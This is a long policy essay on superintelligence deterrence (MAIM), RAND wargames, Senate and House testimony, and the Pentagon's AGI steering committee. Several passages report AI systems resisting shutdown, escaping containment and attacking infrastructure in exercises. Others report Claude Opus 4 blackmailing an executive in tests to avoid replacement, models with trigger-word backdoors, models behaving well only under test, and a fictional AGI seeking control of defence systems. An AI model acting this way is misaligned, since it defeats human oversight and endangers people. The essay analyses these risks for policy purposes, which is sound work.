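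Superintelligence Strategy doesn't propose stopping AI development, however. In its account, the standoff would last until governments can agree on something safer, possibly a slow recursion supervised by several countries, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits.

MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. Another, nonproliferation, concerns terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, protect model weights from theft, and have developers build in safeguards so that a model would refuse to help a stranger make a virus. This part also includes research on keeping a country's own AI under control.

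The third part, competitiveness, most resembles an ordinary hawkish programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that America make advanced chips at home, because China might invade or blockade Taiwan, and use more AI in its economy and armed forces. It puts safety ahead of speed when a country is about to start a recursion, but favours America moving fast until then.

Following all this advice at once is hard. Laboratories would need security that could stop a terrorist group but not the Chinese intelligence services, and a Chinese spy who got in could sell what he stole. Companies that use AI to compete will also automate their own research for commercial reasons, moving closer to a recursion without deciding to start one.

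### Whether anyone can see the red line

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and no single step clearly justifies an attack, a problem they call "salami slicing".

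The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticised MAIM, even though the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed in 2023 that countries agree to halt advanced AI development and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) found MAIM's red lines too vague to monitor. It also found the plan for inspections circular, since a government would need inspections to know when to threaten sabotage, and would need to threaten sabotage to get inspections.

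Jason Ross Arnold warned of errors in both directions in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies might mistake a stockpile of chips for an ordinary cloud service for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. He gave DeepSeek's model of January 2025 as an example of a breakthrough that surprised Washington. (Hendrycks edits the magazine that published this criticism.)

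False alarms could outnumber correct ones. Suppose, as a made-up example, that China watches 20 large American AI projects, one of which is a recursion. Its spies recognise a recursion 90% of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 10% of the time. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. If China attacked on every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

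Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have said they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

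Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with an attack on the power grid helps their case less than they think. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, so generals can be vague about the threshold and still know that an attack has happened, whereas an intelligence recursion might look like ordinary activity in a busy data centre. They are more convincing when they argue that governments could clarify their red lines through regular talks and inspections, but MAIM was initially supposed to work without that kind of cooperation.

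### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one if someone corrupts the run. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild destroyed data centres or spread its computing over many sites. MIRI's analyst had taken part in simulated AI races where the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both projects, but he had not yet seen it halt either one.

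Suppose America is 12 months from superintelligence and China is 18, and each delays the other by six months through sabotage. America still gets there six months before China, so the sabotage achieves very little if the only danger is domination. If loss of control is also a danger, the extra six months could be valuable, provided that researchers spend them on safety and not on repairs.

Eight days after the paper came out, the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a more basic difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argued that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If so, a country threatened with sabotage might as well continue its project.

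Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, would have reason to choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. They also note that the best AI hardware comes from a few fragile supply chains, which powerful states could block for months or years. These are real drawbacks for the rival, but a government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world may accept them.

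A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending "Superintelligence Strategy", suggested that stealing a rival's model weights is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That is true if the fear is domination, but if the fear is misalignment, theft makes things worse because two countries can then lose control of the same system. The paper treats both dangers as reasons for a rival to intervene, but they can lead to opposite choices about how to do it.

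Hendrycks and colleagues expected computing to become less concentrated in the long run and hoped that AI would by then help inspectors find it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what happens if AI doesn't help. If projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, governments could then threaten only missile attacks, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

### Whether the threat invites war

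Under its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might answer a severe enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of attacking an American project. They add that the United States could reject MAIM by hiding and hardening its projects and threatening massive retaliation. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM without clear rules, and it would leave the United States a chance of victory. Many hawks would probably prefer it to leaving American laboratories vulnerable.

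Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals are defending themselves. They also say that most of the danger comes from building superintelligence, not from MAIM. A weak power such as Russia might start a preventive war if it lost hope of catching up, even if no one had proposed MAIM.

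This reply shows that a world without MAIM would also be dangerous, but not that MAIM would make it safer. MAIM might do so if governments use the ladder to warn each other before they do anything drastic. But the ladder may also make the first steps easier, because a general who would never recommend bombing a data centre in Texas might recommend a quiet cyberattack on it.

Critics at RAND have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make America's AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an enemy's AI weapons, without racing or slowing AI down. Some of these defences would probably also work against a misaligned system,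 because a well-protected power grid is harder for any attacker to break into. But their strategy does not make a misaligned system less likely.

### Months or weeks

If spies need six weeks to recognise a recursion, leaders need four to decide what to do, and saboteurs need two to act, the whole response takes 12 weeks. If the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, the attackers have 40 weeks to spare. If it takes eight weeks, the superintelligence will exist while the leaders are still deciding.

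David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections. Even if they are right, a government cannot know in advance whether it is facing a fast or a slow recursion, and Arnold fears that this uncertainty will push each side to attack early. As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja propose using inspections to enforce earlier red lines.

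MIRI would draw the red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Spies can watch a chip factory more easily than a research team, and a factory takes years to build. But MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Earlier red lines would also conflict with the advice on competitiveness in "Superintelligence Strategy", because the chips that would train a superintelligence are also useful for ordinary military and commercial AI.

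### Wang's warning of November 2026

Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, joined Meta in June 2025 as its first chief AI officer, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay on X called "Superintelligence is arriving". Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's Claude models. Wang took this as a sign that AI would soon outperform the best people in nearly every field.

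Alexandr Wang found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a system 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) and other outlets. He also expected AI to speed up weapons research. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reported that he accused his industry of "lazy thinking" for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely.

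His proposals were much less definite than his warning. He said the industry should reject a "handover" of society to AI and probably take "meaningfully different actions" from its "default path". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he added in a separate post that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and signed the September accord. He also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all AI companies to use the "vast majority" of their computing power to serve people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

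Zuckerberg's proposal comes closest to setting a limit, but the limit is loose. A company with a million chips could give customers 90% of them and still have 100,000 for automated research. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian wanted companies to immediately stop training new frontier models while governments negotiated a deal with China.

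Wang's 2026 warning about recursion was much the same as the one he had put his name to in March 2025, when he was a defence contractor calling for victory over China. His remedy had changed more. Superintelligence Strategy proposed that governments threaten one another with sabotage, and its executive summary said that "voluntary industry pauses" could not change the military rivalry over AI. In 2026 he pointed to a voluntary accord and to his own company's restraint. TheWrap's long extracts from his posts include nothing about China, sabotage or deterrence.

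Wang may still believe in MAIM, since an executive writing to his own industry has little reason to discuss missile strikes. His words also fit the paper's hope for slow, supervised recursion, because he ruled out only the "fully unconstrained" kind. But the paper called for several governments to supervise it, while the accord relies on the companies' own reviews and outside auditors. If Meta began a recursion without supervision by several governments, China would have a reason under the paper Wang signed in 2025 to sabotage his laboratory.

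## How defence analysts and officers describe misaligned AGI

In February 2025, a few weeks before *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five problems that AGI could pose for American security. Mitre took the list to the Senate in March:

1. AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon", such as an overwhelming cyberattack.
2. It might shift the balance of power more slowly, towards the countries that put it to the best use.
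3. It might coach people with no expertise through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
4. It might become an artificial entity, an actor with its own agency that people do not control.
5. The race to build it might start a war, because each side could misjudge how far ahead the other was.

### The artificial entity

Mitre asked the senators to imagine an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes the system its makers kept it in and acts across the internet. It could be misaligned, in much the sense that alignment researchers use, and at worst its objectives would give it a reason to resist being switched off. He cited Yoshua Bengio, who had testified to another Senate subcommittee in 2023. A system ordered to win a cyber campaign cannot win it once it is shut down, so preventing the shutdown helps it carry out its orders, whether or not it hates people or fears death.

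Mitre's written testimony has about 115 words on the artificial entity and about 75 on the wonder weapon. But he opened with a question that also concerned the balance of power in cyberspace: what would the government do if a company's next model could match a million top programmers? Including that question, the weapon gets about 145 words. The next day The Washington Times (2025) led its story with the wonder weapons. In a RAND video, Mitre goes through the five problems, but his account of the artificial entity ends when it gets out of the box, before he reaches misalignment.

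In his written testimony, Mitre asked only that the Pentagon check its next defence strategy against the five problems. In the video, he also wanted national-security staff to understand the technology, since the government isn't developing it. He wanted the government to look for military uses, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", by giving operators enough computing power to experiment. And he wanted plans ready for contingencies such as loss of control or a Chinese lead.

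So he wants the government to start looking for the weapon and to plan for an escape. These aims are compatible, and operators who experiment with a system may well be the first to see it misbehave. But he didn't ask for tests of whether a system would resist shutdown, or for research on preventing such resistance. In a talk that June, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. The search for a wonder weapon is an obvious example, because it would frighten rivals and leave less time to check whether the weapon obeys.

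### When officials face a rogue AI

Danzig advised the military in 2018 to rehearse accidents involving its own technology. RAND has since built similar exercises for AGI. According to Rich Girven of RAND, it had run 52 of them by October 2025, using nine scenarios. In each exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising the president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, which began in spring 2025. Participants played cabinet-level officials on the National Security Council. They learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

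The players' choices depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they might want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. They saw that America could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

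How sure officials need to be that China launched an attack before confronting it depends on which mistake they think is worse. Suppose, for illustration, they think confronting China over a rogue AI's attack is three times as harmful as seeking China's help after an attack by China. They should then confront China only if they are more than 75% sure it was responsible. If they think the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and it is lower still for a hawk who thinks trusting Beijing is the worse mistake. The players also said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, so a rogue AI that kept attacking could provoke a confrontation with China before anyone knew who was responsible.

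Some cases would not fit any of the players' categories. An agent might escape from a Chinese laboratory and attack American power stations though no one in Beijing had ordered it. The players asked for ways to trace an agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack, but officials who traced an agent to its owner could easily assume the attack was intentional. MAIM, in which governments quietly sabotage each other's AI, would add to the confusion.

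In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. In all four runs the players called cooperation with China vital, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis. They also wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

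The players still asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while America was distracted. In every run, some also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and wanted plans to keep AI research going through the attack.

The exercises are limited evidence about officials, because analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places. Only the last run had current or former officials in every place. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn, who also supports campaigns about the dangers of AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

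A bigger limitation is that the organisers told the players a rogue AI was responsible. In a real crisis, someone would have to convince a president of that while other advisers blamed China, and the evidence might stay ambiguous for weeks.

In another set of exercises, the danger was still in the future and the players disagreed about how to respond. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran the scenario described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* six times. Players first heard that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within a year, then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Those who played down threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

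Everyone wanted to talk to Beijing once the robots had escaped, but only some had wanted to beforehand, when talks might have prevented the escape. The fear of losing control therefore changed what people recommended, but only for those who already had it.

### Is the danger in the race?

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned five papers about the race to AGI. In the resulting volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about when the race is most dangerous and whether winning it would matter much.

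Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when no government is sure what the others have. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while uncertain about each other. She would rather get through this period quickly, provided governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and the computing power that projects use. AGI might then make war less likely by forecasting how a blockade or sanctions would escalate.

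Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the speed is what makes the race dangerous. Outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, he notes, whereas companies sometimes used to hold a finished model back for many months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow for relaxing safeguards if competitors do. He expects competition to make four kinds of crisis more likely:

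- a war that automated systems escalate before people can intervene
- an attack on a country that seems about to gain an overwhelming advantage
- a catastrophic biological attack or cyberattack that someone carries out with AI
- loss of control of an advanced system

Brundage thinks it's getting easier to build systems that can identify what people want, but that it's harder to make systems care about it. An AI whose goal was to advance mathematics might break out of its developer's network just to work with less interference.

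Part of the disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. Kreps assumed that it was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave decades of uncertainty that racing could shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and racing will mostly reduce safety.

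Kreps's plan also depends on rivals showing one another their progress, which a government afraid of losing has reason to hide. She recognises this problem, but hopes that even rivals will accept some openness to avoid a catastrophic mistake. She also assumes that AGI would be an honest, if imperfect, forecaster. But if Washington and Beijing relied on similar misaligned systems, both governments might get the same bad advice in the same crisis.

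Neither of them thinks the main danger comes afterwards, when one country has AGI and could use it to dominate the others. Aschenbrenner feared that, and James Fearon, another political scientist, wrote his paper about it.

### Does AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons matter mainly because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AGI would change that only if it made possible either a surprise attack that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts that it could do either.

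An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at nearly the same moment. Suppose 1,000 separate things have to go right and each is 99.9% reliable, an invented figure. The chance that all of them do is about 37%. If each is 99.99% reliable, the chance rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing cities. The true figure might be higher or lower, because a planner could add backups and real failures are not independent. Fearon argues that nobody could test the estimate without starting the war.

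The defender can also adapt. A general can choose his route by tossing a coin, which a machine can't predict because it lacks the necessary information. Crews can cut nuclear systems off from outside networks, and submarines can hide in Lake Superior. If missile defences became perfect, a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's territory, perhaps along existing drug-smuggling routes.

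If Fearon is right, states have much less reason to launch a crash programme to reach AGI first, or to bomb a rival's data centres to stop it. But Karl Mueller of RAND argues in his own paper that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do, so a mistaken belief that a rival is about to win could still start a war. He advises America not to oversell AGI's military promise while the country leads the race and its rival is nervous.

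Of the worries on RAND's list, Fearon considers the wonder weapon and the shift in global power overrated, and thinks that the coaching of non-experts, and to some extent instability, deserve more attention. He writes that he has no "considered views" on the artificial entity.

His defences against a rival's AGI would still affect the problem of control. Cutting nuclear systems off from outside networks protects them from a disobedient AI as well as an enemy. But he also suggests that a country could program its missiles to need no contact after launch, which he admits would be dangerous. Such missiles, like bombs hidden in a foreign city, would make retaliation more certain but would also make unauthorised or mistaken use harder to prevent. Fear of AGI could therefore weaken control over nuclear weapons even if no AI ever disobeyed.

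### An AGI asks for the keys

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson 2026), published by Marine Corps University Press in February 2026, gives a much more alarming account. It begins with a story in which OpenAI announces an early form of AGI in late 2026 and China gets its own the next year, partly by theft. The American government seizes the technology at home, and by 2030 its AGI has brought cures, wealth and missile defences. The AGI then begs American leaders for access to every defence system, insisting that nothing else can stop the Chinese AGI.

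One AGI takes full control on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI concludes that it is almost certainly under threat, and the two machines destroy each other. They also destroy nearly all advanced technology, which sets humanity back to the seventeenth century, and neither side knows who won.

Ben Zweibelson, a retired Army officer who writes about military theory, tells a story in which an AGI asks for control and frightened leaders agree, whereas the AGI in Mitre's example breaks out. Zweibelson's AGI may even be sincere about the Chinese threat. Officers might find his version easier to believe than a machine that escapes from a laboratory. Aschenbrenner also expected fear of a rival to make armed forces hand over control.

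The story also has a rule that no AGI may harm a human being. The two machines seem to obey it, since their war never directly harms people, though it ruins everything people depend on. Like the call-centre worker who hangs up on difficult customers, the machines satisfy the rule without achieving its purpose.

Zweibelson divides the debate into "boomers", who think AI will remain a tool, "doomers", who expect an apocalypse, and "groomers", who hope to guide AGI towards a good outcome. He criticises boomers who assume that people could always switch off a rogue system. He expects advanced systems to write code that people cannot understand, so that none of today's alignment techniques would work on them.

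He still wants the "Free World" to win the race, and to avert the existential risks that any winner would face. He also calls AI the greatest weapon system that humans will ever create. He sees misaligned AGI as both a weapon and a threat, but his two aims conflict, because if alignment techniques are going to fail at that point, getting there sooner leaves less time to find replacements.

This article is one theorist's work and does not represent the view of the Marine Corps, but it shows that a military publisher was willing to print the idea that America's AGI, and not just China's, might end the country.

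### Errors rather than aims

In a footnote, Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI might gain control of military forces on a large scale and start wars by itself. He thinks this is "unlikely and avoidable", at least in the near term. Kreps worries more about hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make as readily as true ones. A government that bases several decisions on such an error might unintentionally escalate a crisis. She wants armed forces to test systems early and agree on what to do about known faults, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft.

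There is a good case for concentrating on errors, because they happen now and a commander can count them and demand improvement without settling whether a machine has aims. Armed forces also have long experience with equipment that fails. Fearon notes that when a system breaks down in a cyber conflict, its operators may not know whether an enemy or their own mistake caused it. A record of ordinary faults would help them tell the difference.

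But maintenance records work for aircraft because an aircraft does not behave differently when it is inspected. An AI system that behaved well only under test would have an excellent record. Mueller's "avoidable" also depends on leaders refusing to hand over their forces, and the leaders Zweibelson describes hand them over because they are afraid of China. Mueller wrote about ten months before the agent break-ins of July 2026. Those agents controlled no weapons, so the break-ins don't prove him wrong, but they make it harder to treat disobedience as a distant problem.

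### What the laboratories are left to do

The players in the Robot Insurgency runs listed many things they lacked, including a way to trace attacks quickly, switches to shut down particular robots and vehicles, communications that an AI could not compromise, and backups for finance, food and health care. They also wanted rules of engagement for fighting an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. Most of these are familiar military tasks, and most would also help against Chinese hackers, which should make them easier to fund.

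Almost everything on the lists would be used after control has been lost. The players wanted the government to be able to analyse an AI quickly, but many pointed out that the people who know how are mostly in private companies, so the government might have to depend on those companies in the middle of a crisis. The lists did not include how to build a system that wouldn't need fighting. Other exercises in the series concern misuse and accidents. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) took 119 participants through a scenario in which an AI-generated virus was accidentally released.

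This division of labour makes sense if the laboratories do their part. Soldiers do not know how to train a language model, and few people would want them to take over the research. But Brundage complains that competition leads the laboratories to cut corners. He wants governments to agree on minimum safety standards, check compliance partly by tracking the chips that large projects need, and withhold chips from companies or countries that break the rules. His list of crises resembles a defence planner's, but most of his remedies would apply before a system escaped.

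RAND has moved some way towards treating the two problems together. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) urges strategists to plan for a world in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and for enough stability among rival powers to build it.

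## Congress before the summer of 2026: hearings, bills and a Pentagon committee on AGI

On 25 June 2025, three months after Mitre told senators about an artificial entity, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Its members work on rivalry with China, so their questions are a fair test of how hawks react when told that AI might not obey the people using it as a weapon.

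### A morning with the China committee

According to the transcript of *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. The top Democrat at the time, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. Within a minute he had moved from machines that nobody controls to AI under a government's control, warning that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to watch and suppress Americans. He also said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe, and that he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values.

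The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient. He described a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional firm. Emails implied that a newer system would soon replace the model, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said that models from every major laboratory had done similar things in tests, though not yet in the real world.

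Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic had shown that someone can train a model to act normally until a trigger word appears, and that one of his teams would need about a month to check a single model for this. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

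He had good reason, because publishing a test tells people that a model will blackmail someone but doesn't stop the model. Clark put the danger mainly in Chinese models, but an aim that an American model picked up by accident could be as hard to find as one that a Chinese engineer planted. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark argued that the difficulty of testing shows a need for trust in developers, but it could equally show a need for someone else to do the checking. He did ask Congress to pay for federal tests of behaviour like the blackmail, but under Anthropic's voluntary agreement with the government, the company still decides when to release a model.

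Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said safety and speed seemed to conflict and asked how much getting safety right would hurt America's chances, a question most hearings avoid. Clark saw no trade-off so far. He said airbags and seat belts had made people more willing to buy cars, and that safe AI would sell better too. "I want to believe you are right", Johnson answered, and he put the question to Mahnken, who said "Absolutely" and added that he worried more about America tying itself in knots over everything that could happen. Mahnken suspected that China was not having a similar conversation about risk, but a Chinese government committee had published its warning about AI seizing control nine months earlier.

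Clark's car comparison works for faults that buyers can see. Customers can look up a crash rating, but they can't check a model for hidden aims, so they can't reward the company whose model has none. Clark gave a different answer later that morning, when Ro Khanna asked whether outside checks should be compulsory for high-risk uses. He said the question illustrated the challenge of weighing safety against moving as quickly as possible. He thought it was too early to make checks compulsory until people agreed on the tests, which he hoped would take a year. He had forecast that AI equal to "a country of geniuses" would be months away by then.

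Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked how America could use AI that does its own research while keeping China from doing the same. Clark said nobody would want a system to design its successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Moran also asked what red line China must not cross. Beall put it at the point where a system can build its own successors. *Superintelligence Strategy* draws much the same line, and it would apply to an American company as well. Moran agreed that the line was critical, then repeated that America had to win.

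Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of its systems, and whether any country's failure, "including our own", could create an independent AI that everyone would have to contend with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers, but the transcript contains none.

Of the 14 members who spoke, two Democrats (Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda) and two Republicans (Dunn and Moran) raised the danger of an AI acting against the people in charge of it. The count covers one committee on one morning, so it is weak evidence about Congress as a whole. Enthusiasm for racing also came from both parties. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project because he thought the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the century's superpower. He asked about energy and chips, but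 not about whether the winner could control what it had built.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the members' awareness of AGI as "unthinkable just months ago". The House Select Committee on the CCP followed up more conventionally that week, publicising a letter from Moolenaar on exporting American AI without helping China's army. The committee's *Hearings* lists ten hearings between July 2025 and September 2026, and the only title that mentions AI is "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Members may have asked about controlling AI at hearings on other topics, but none of the ten was about it.

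### Beall's two races

Beall is the clearest example in Congress's records of a hawk who fears misalignment. At the Pentagon he helped launch the Joint AI Center, which was meant to bring AI into the armed forces, and he later co-founded Gladstone AI. He told the committee that letting China's military buy, steal and download American technology was "a dereliction of duty", and that AI could make American forces "twice as lethal at half the cost".

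He also told it that America was in two races. In the first, the two countries use AI as a tool to compete for commercial and military advantage. He called the second, towards superintelligence, "humanity against time", because people might lose control of it whichever country built it.

His plan, "protect, promote, prepare", is meant to serve both. To protect American technology, he wanted tighter enforcement of chip controls, citing an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China in the previous year. He wanted to stop Chinese users from renting restricted chips through cloud services. He also wanted to bar developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain capability, since China can run a downloaded model on the chips it already has. To promote American technology, he wanted deregulation, sales to allies and faster delivery of AI to soldiers and spies.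 To prepare, he asked Congress to support a classified programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control, and to be ready to talk to China.

The plan depends on export controls. Beall told the committee that each country's relative speed is what matters, so America can take some care at home if it also slows China down. He also favoured federal guardrails because he thought lax rules on nuclear power had led to an accident and then to such heavy regulation that the country lost the industry.

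Beall was blunter in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a talk published a month before the hearing. Comparing the talk with his written testimony (Beall, 2025) and his spoken remarks shows which points he reserved for each audience.

| | Talk | Written testimony | Spoken testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to superintelligence | "Only survived", never won | The same | Leaves this out |
| Agreement with China | America needs a treaty | It may need one | "Narrow dialogue" if uncontrollable AI looks imminent |
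| Testing for loss of control | Classified programme | None | Classified programme |
| Alignment research | Funding to match the Manhattan Project | None | None |
| Nationalising AI companies | An option to prepare | None | None |

He had about five minutes to address the committee, which explains some of the cuts from his written testimony. But he also scaled back the treaty proposal, and he assured members that he was not suggesting "we send the Facebook friend requests". The former Pentagon official evidently thought that talks with Beijing were the hardest part of his plan to sell.

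The weakest part of Beall's plan is the separation between the two races. A firm that automates its own research to beat Chinese rivals may cross his red line while winning the race he wants it to win. The competitive part of *Superintelligence Strategy* has the same problem. Beall didn't say who would stop such a firm.

Figures in Clark's written testimony suggest how far away that line was in mid-2025. Anthropic had asked several models to speed up the training of another AI model. DeepSeek's updated R1 achieved a median gain of 8.5%, Claude Opus 4 200%, and an experienced human engineer 400%. Anthropic was measuring its own model and a competitor's, but if the figures are roughly right, Beall was wrong to say in his talk that China had erased the American lead, and there was more room for the testing he wanted.

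Beall also disagrees with the advocates of sabotage. In the talk he called talk of bombing data centres "irresponsible rhetoric" and wanted America and Britain to be ready to deter such attacks. He hoped instead for a treaty with verification. The chip tracking that Moolenaar proposed to stop smuggling might help verify one, since inspectors would need to know where the chips are, though nobody at the hearing linked the two.

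### A committee for systems that don't exist yet

Five weeks after the hearing, a senator introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Congress, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*). LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) dates the bill to 31 July. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, kept most of the idea but gave the committee a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

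The law gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The committee must meet at least every three months.

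Congress told the committee to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. Lawfare noted that Congress didn't define AGI. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to chips modelled on the brain, assess whether rivals are pursuing it, and develop defences against its use. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported the plan when negotiators from both chambers agreed on it.

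The text comes closest to addressing loss of control when it requires the committee to assess how commanders will keep oversight and whether people can override AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls". The committee must also propose guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". An override is a start, but it works only if the operator notices something is wrong and the system doesn't resist. Congress didn't ask the committee to examine either condition.

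Two officials who might press the point have no guaranteed seat on the committee: the director of operational test and evaluation, whose staff look for faults in weapons before troops depend on them, and the under secretary for policy, who helps approve autonomous weapons. The defence secretary can add them.

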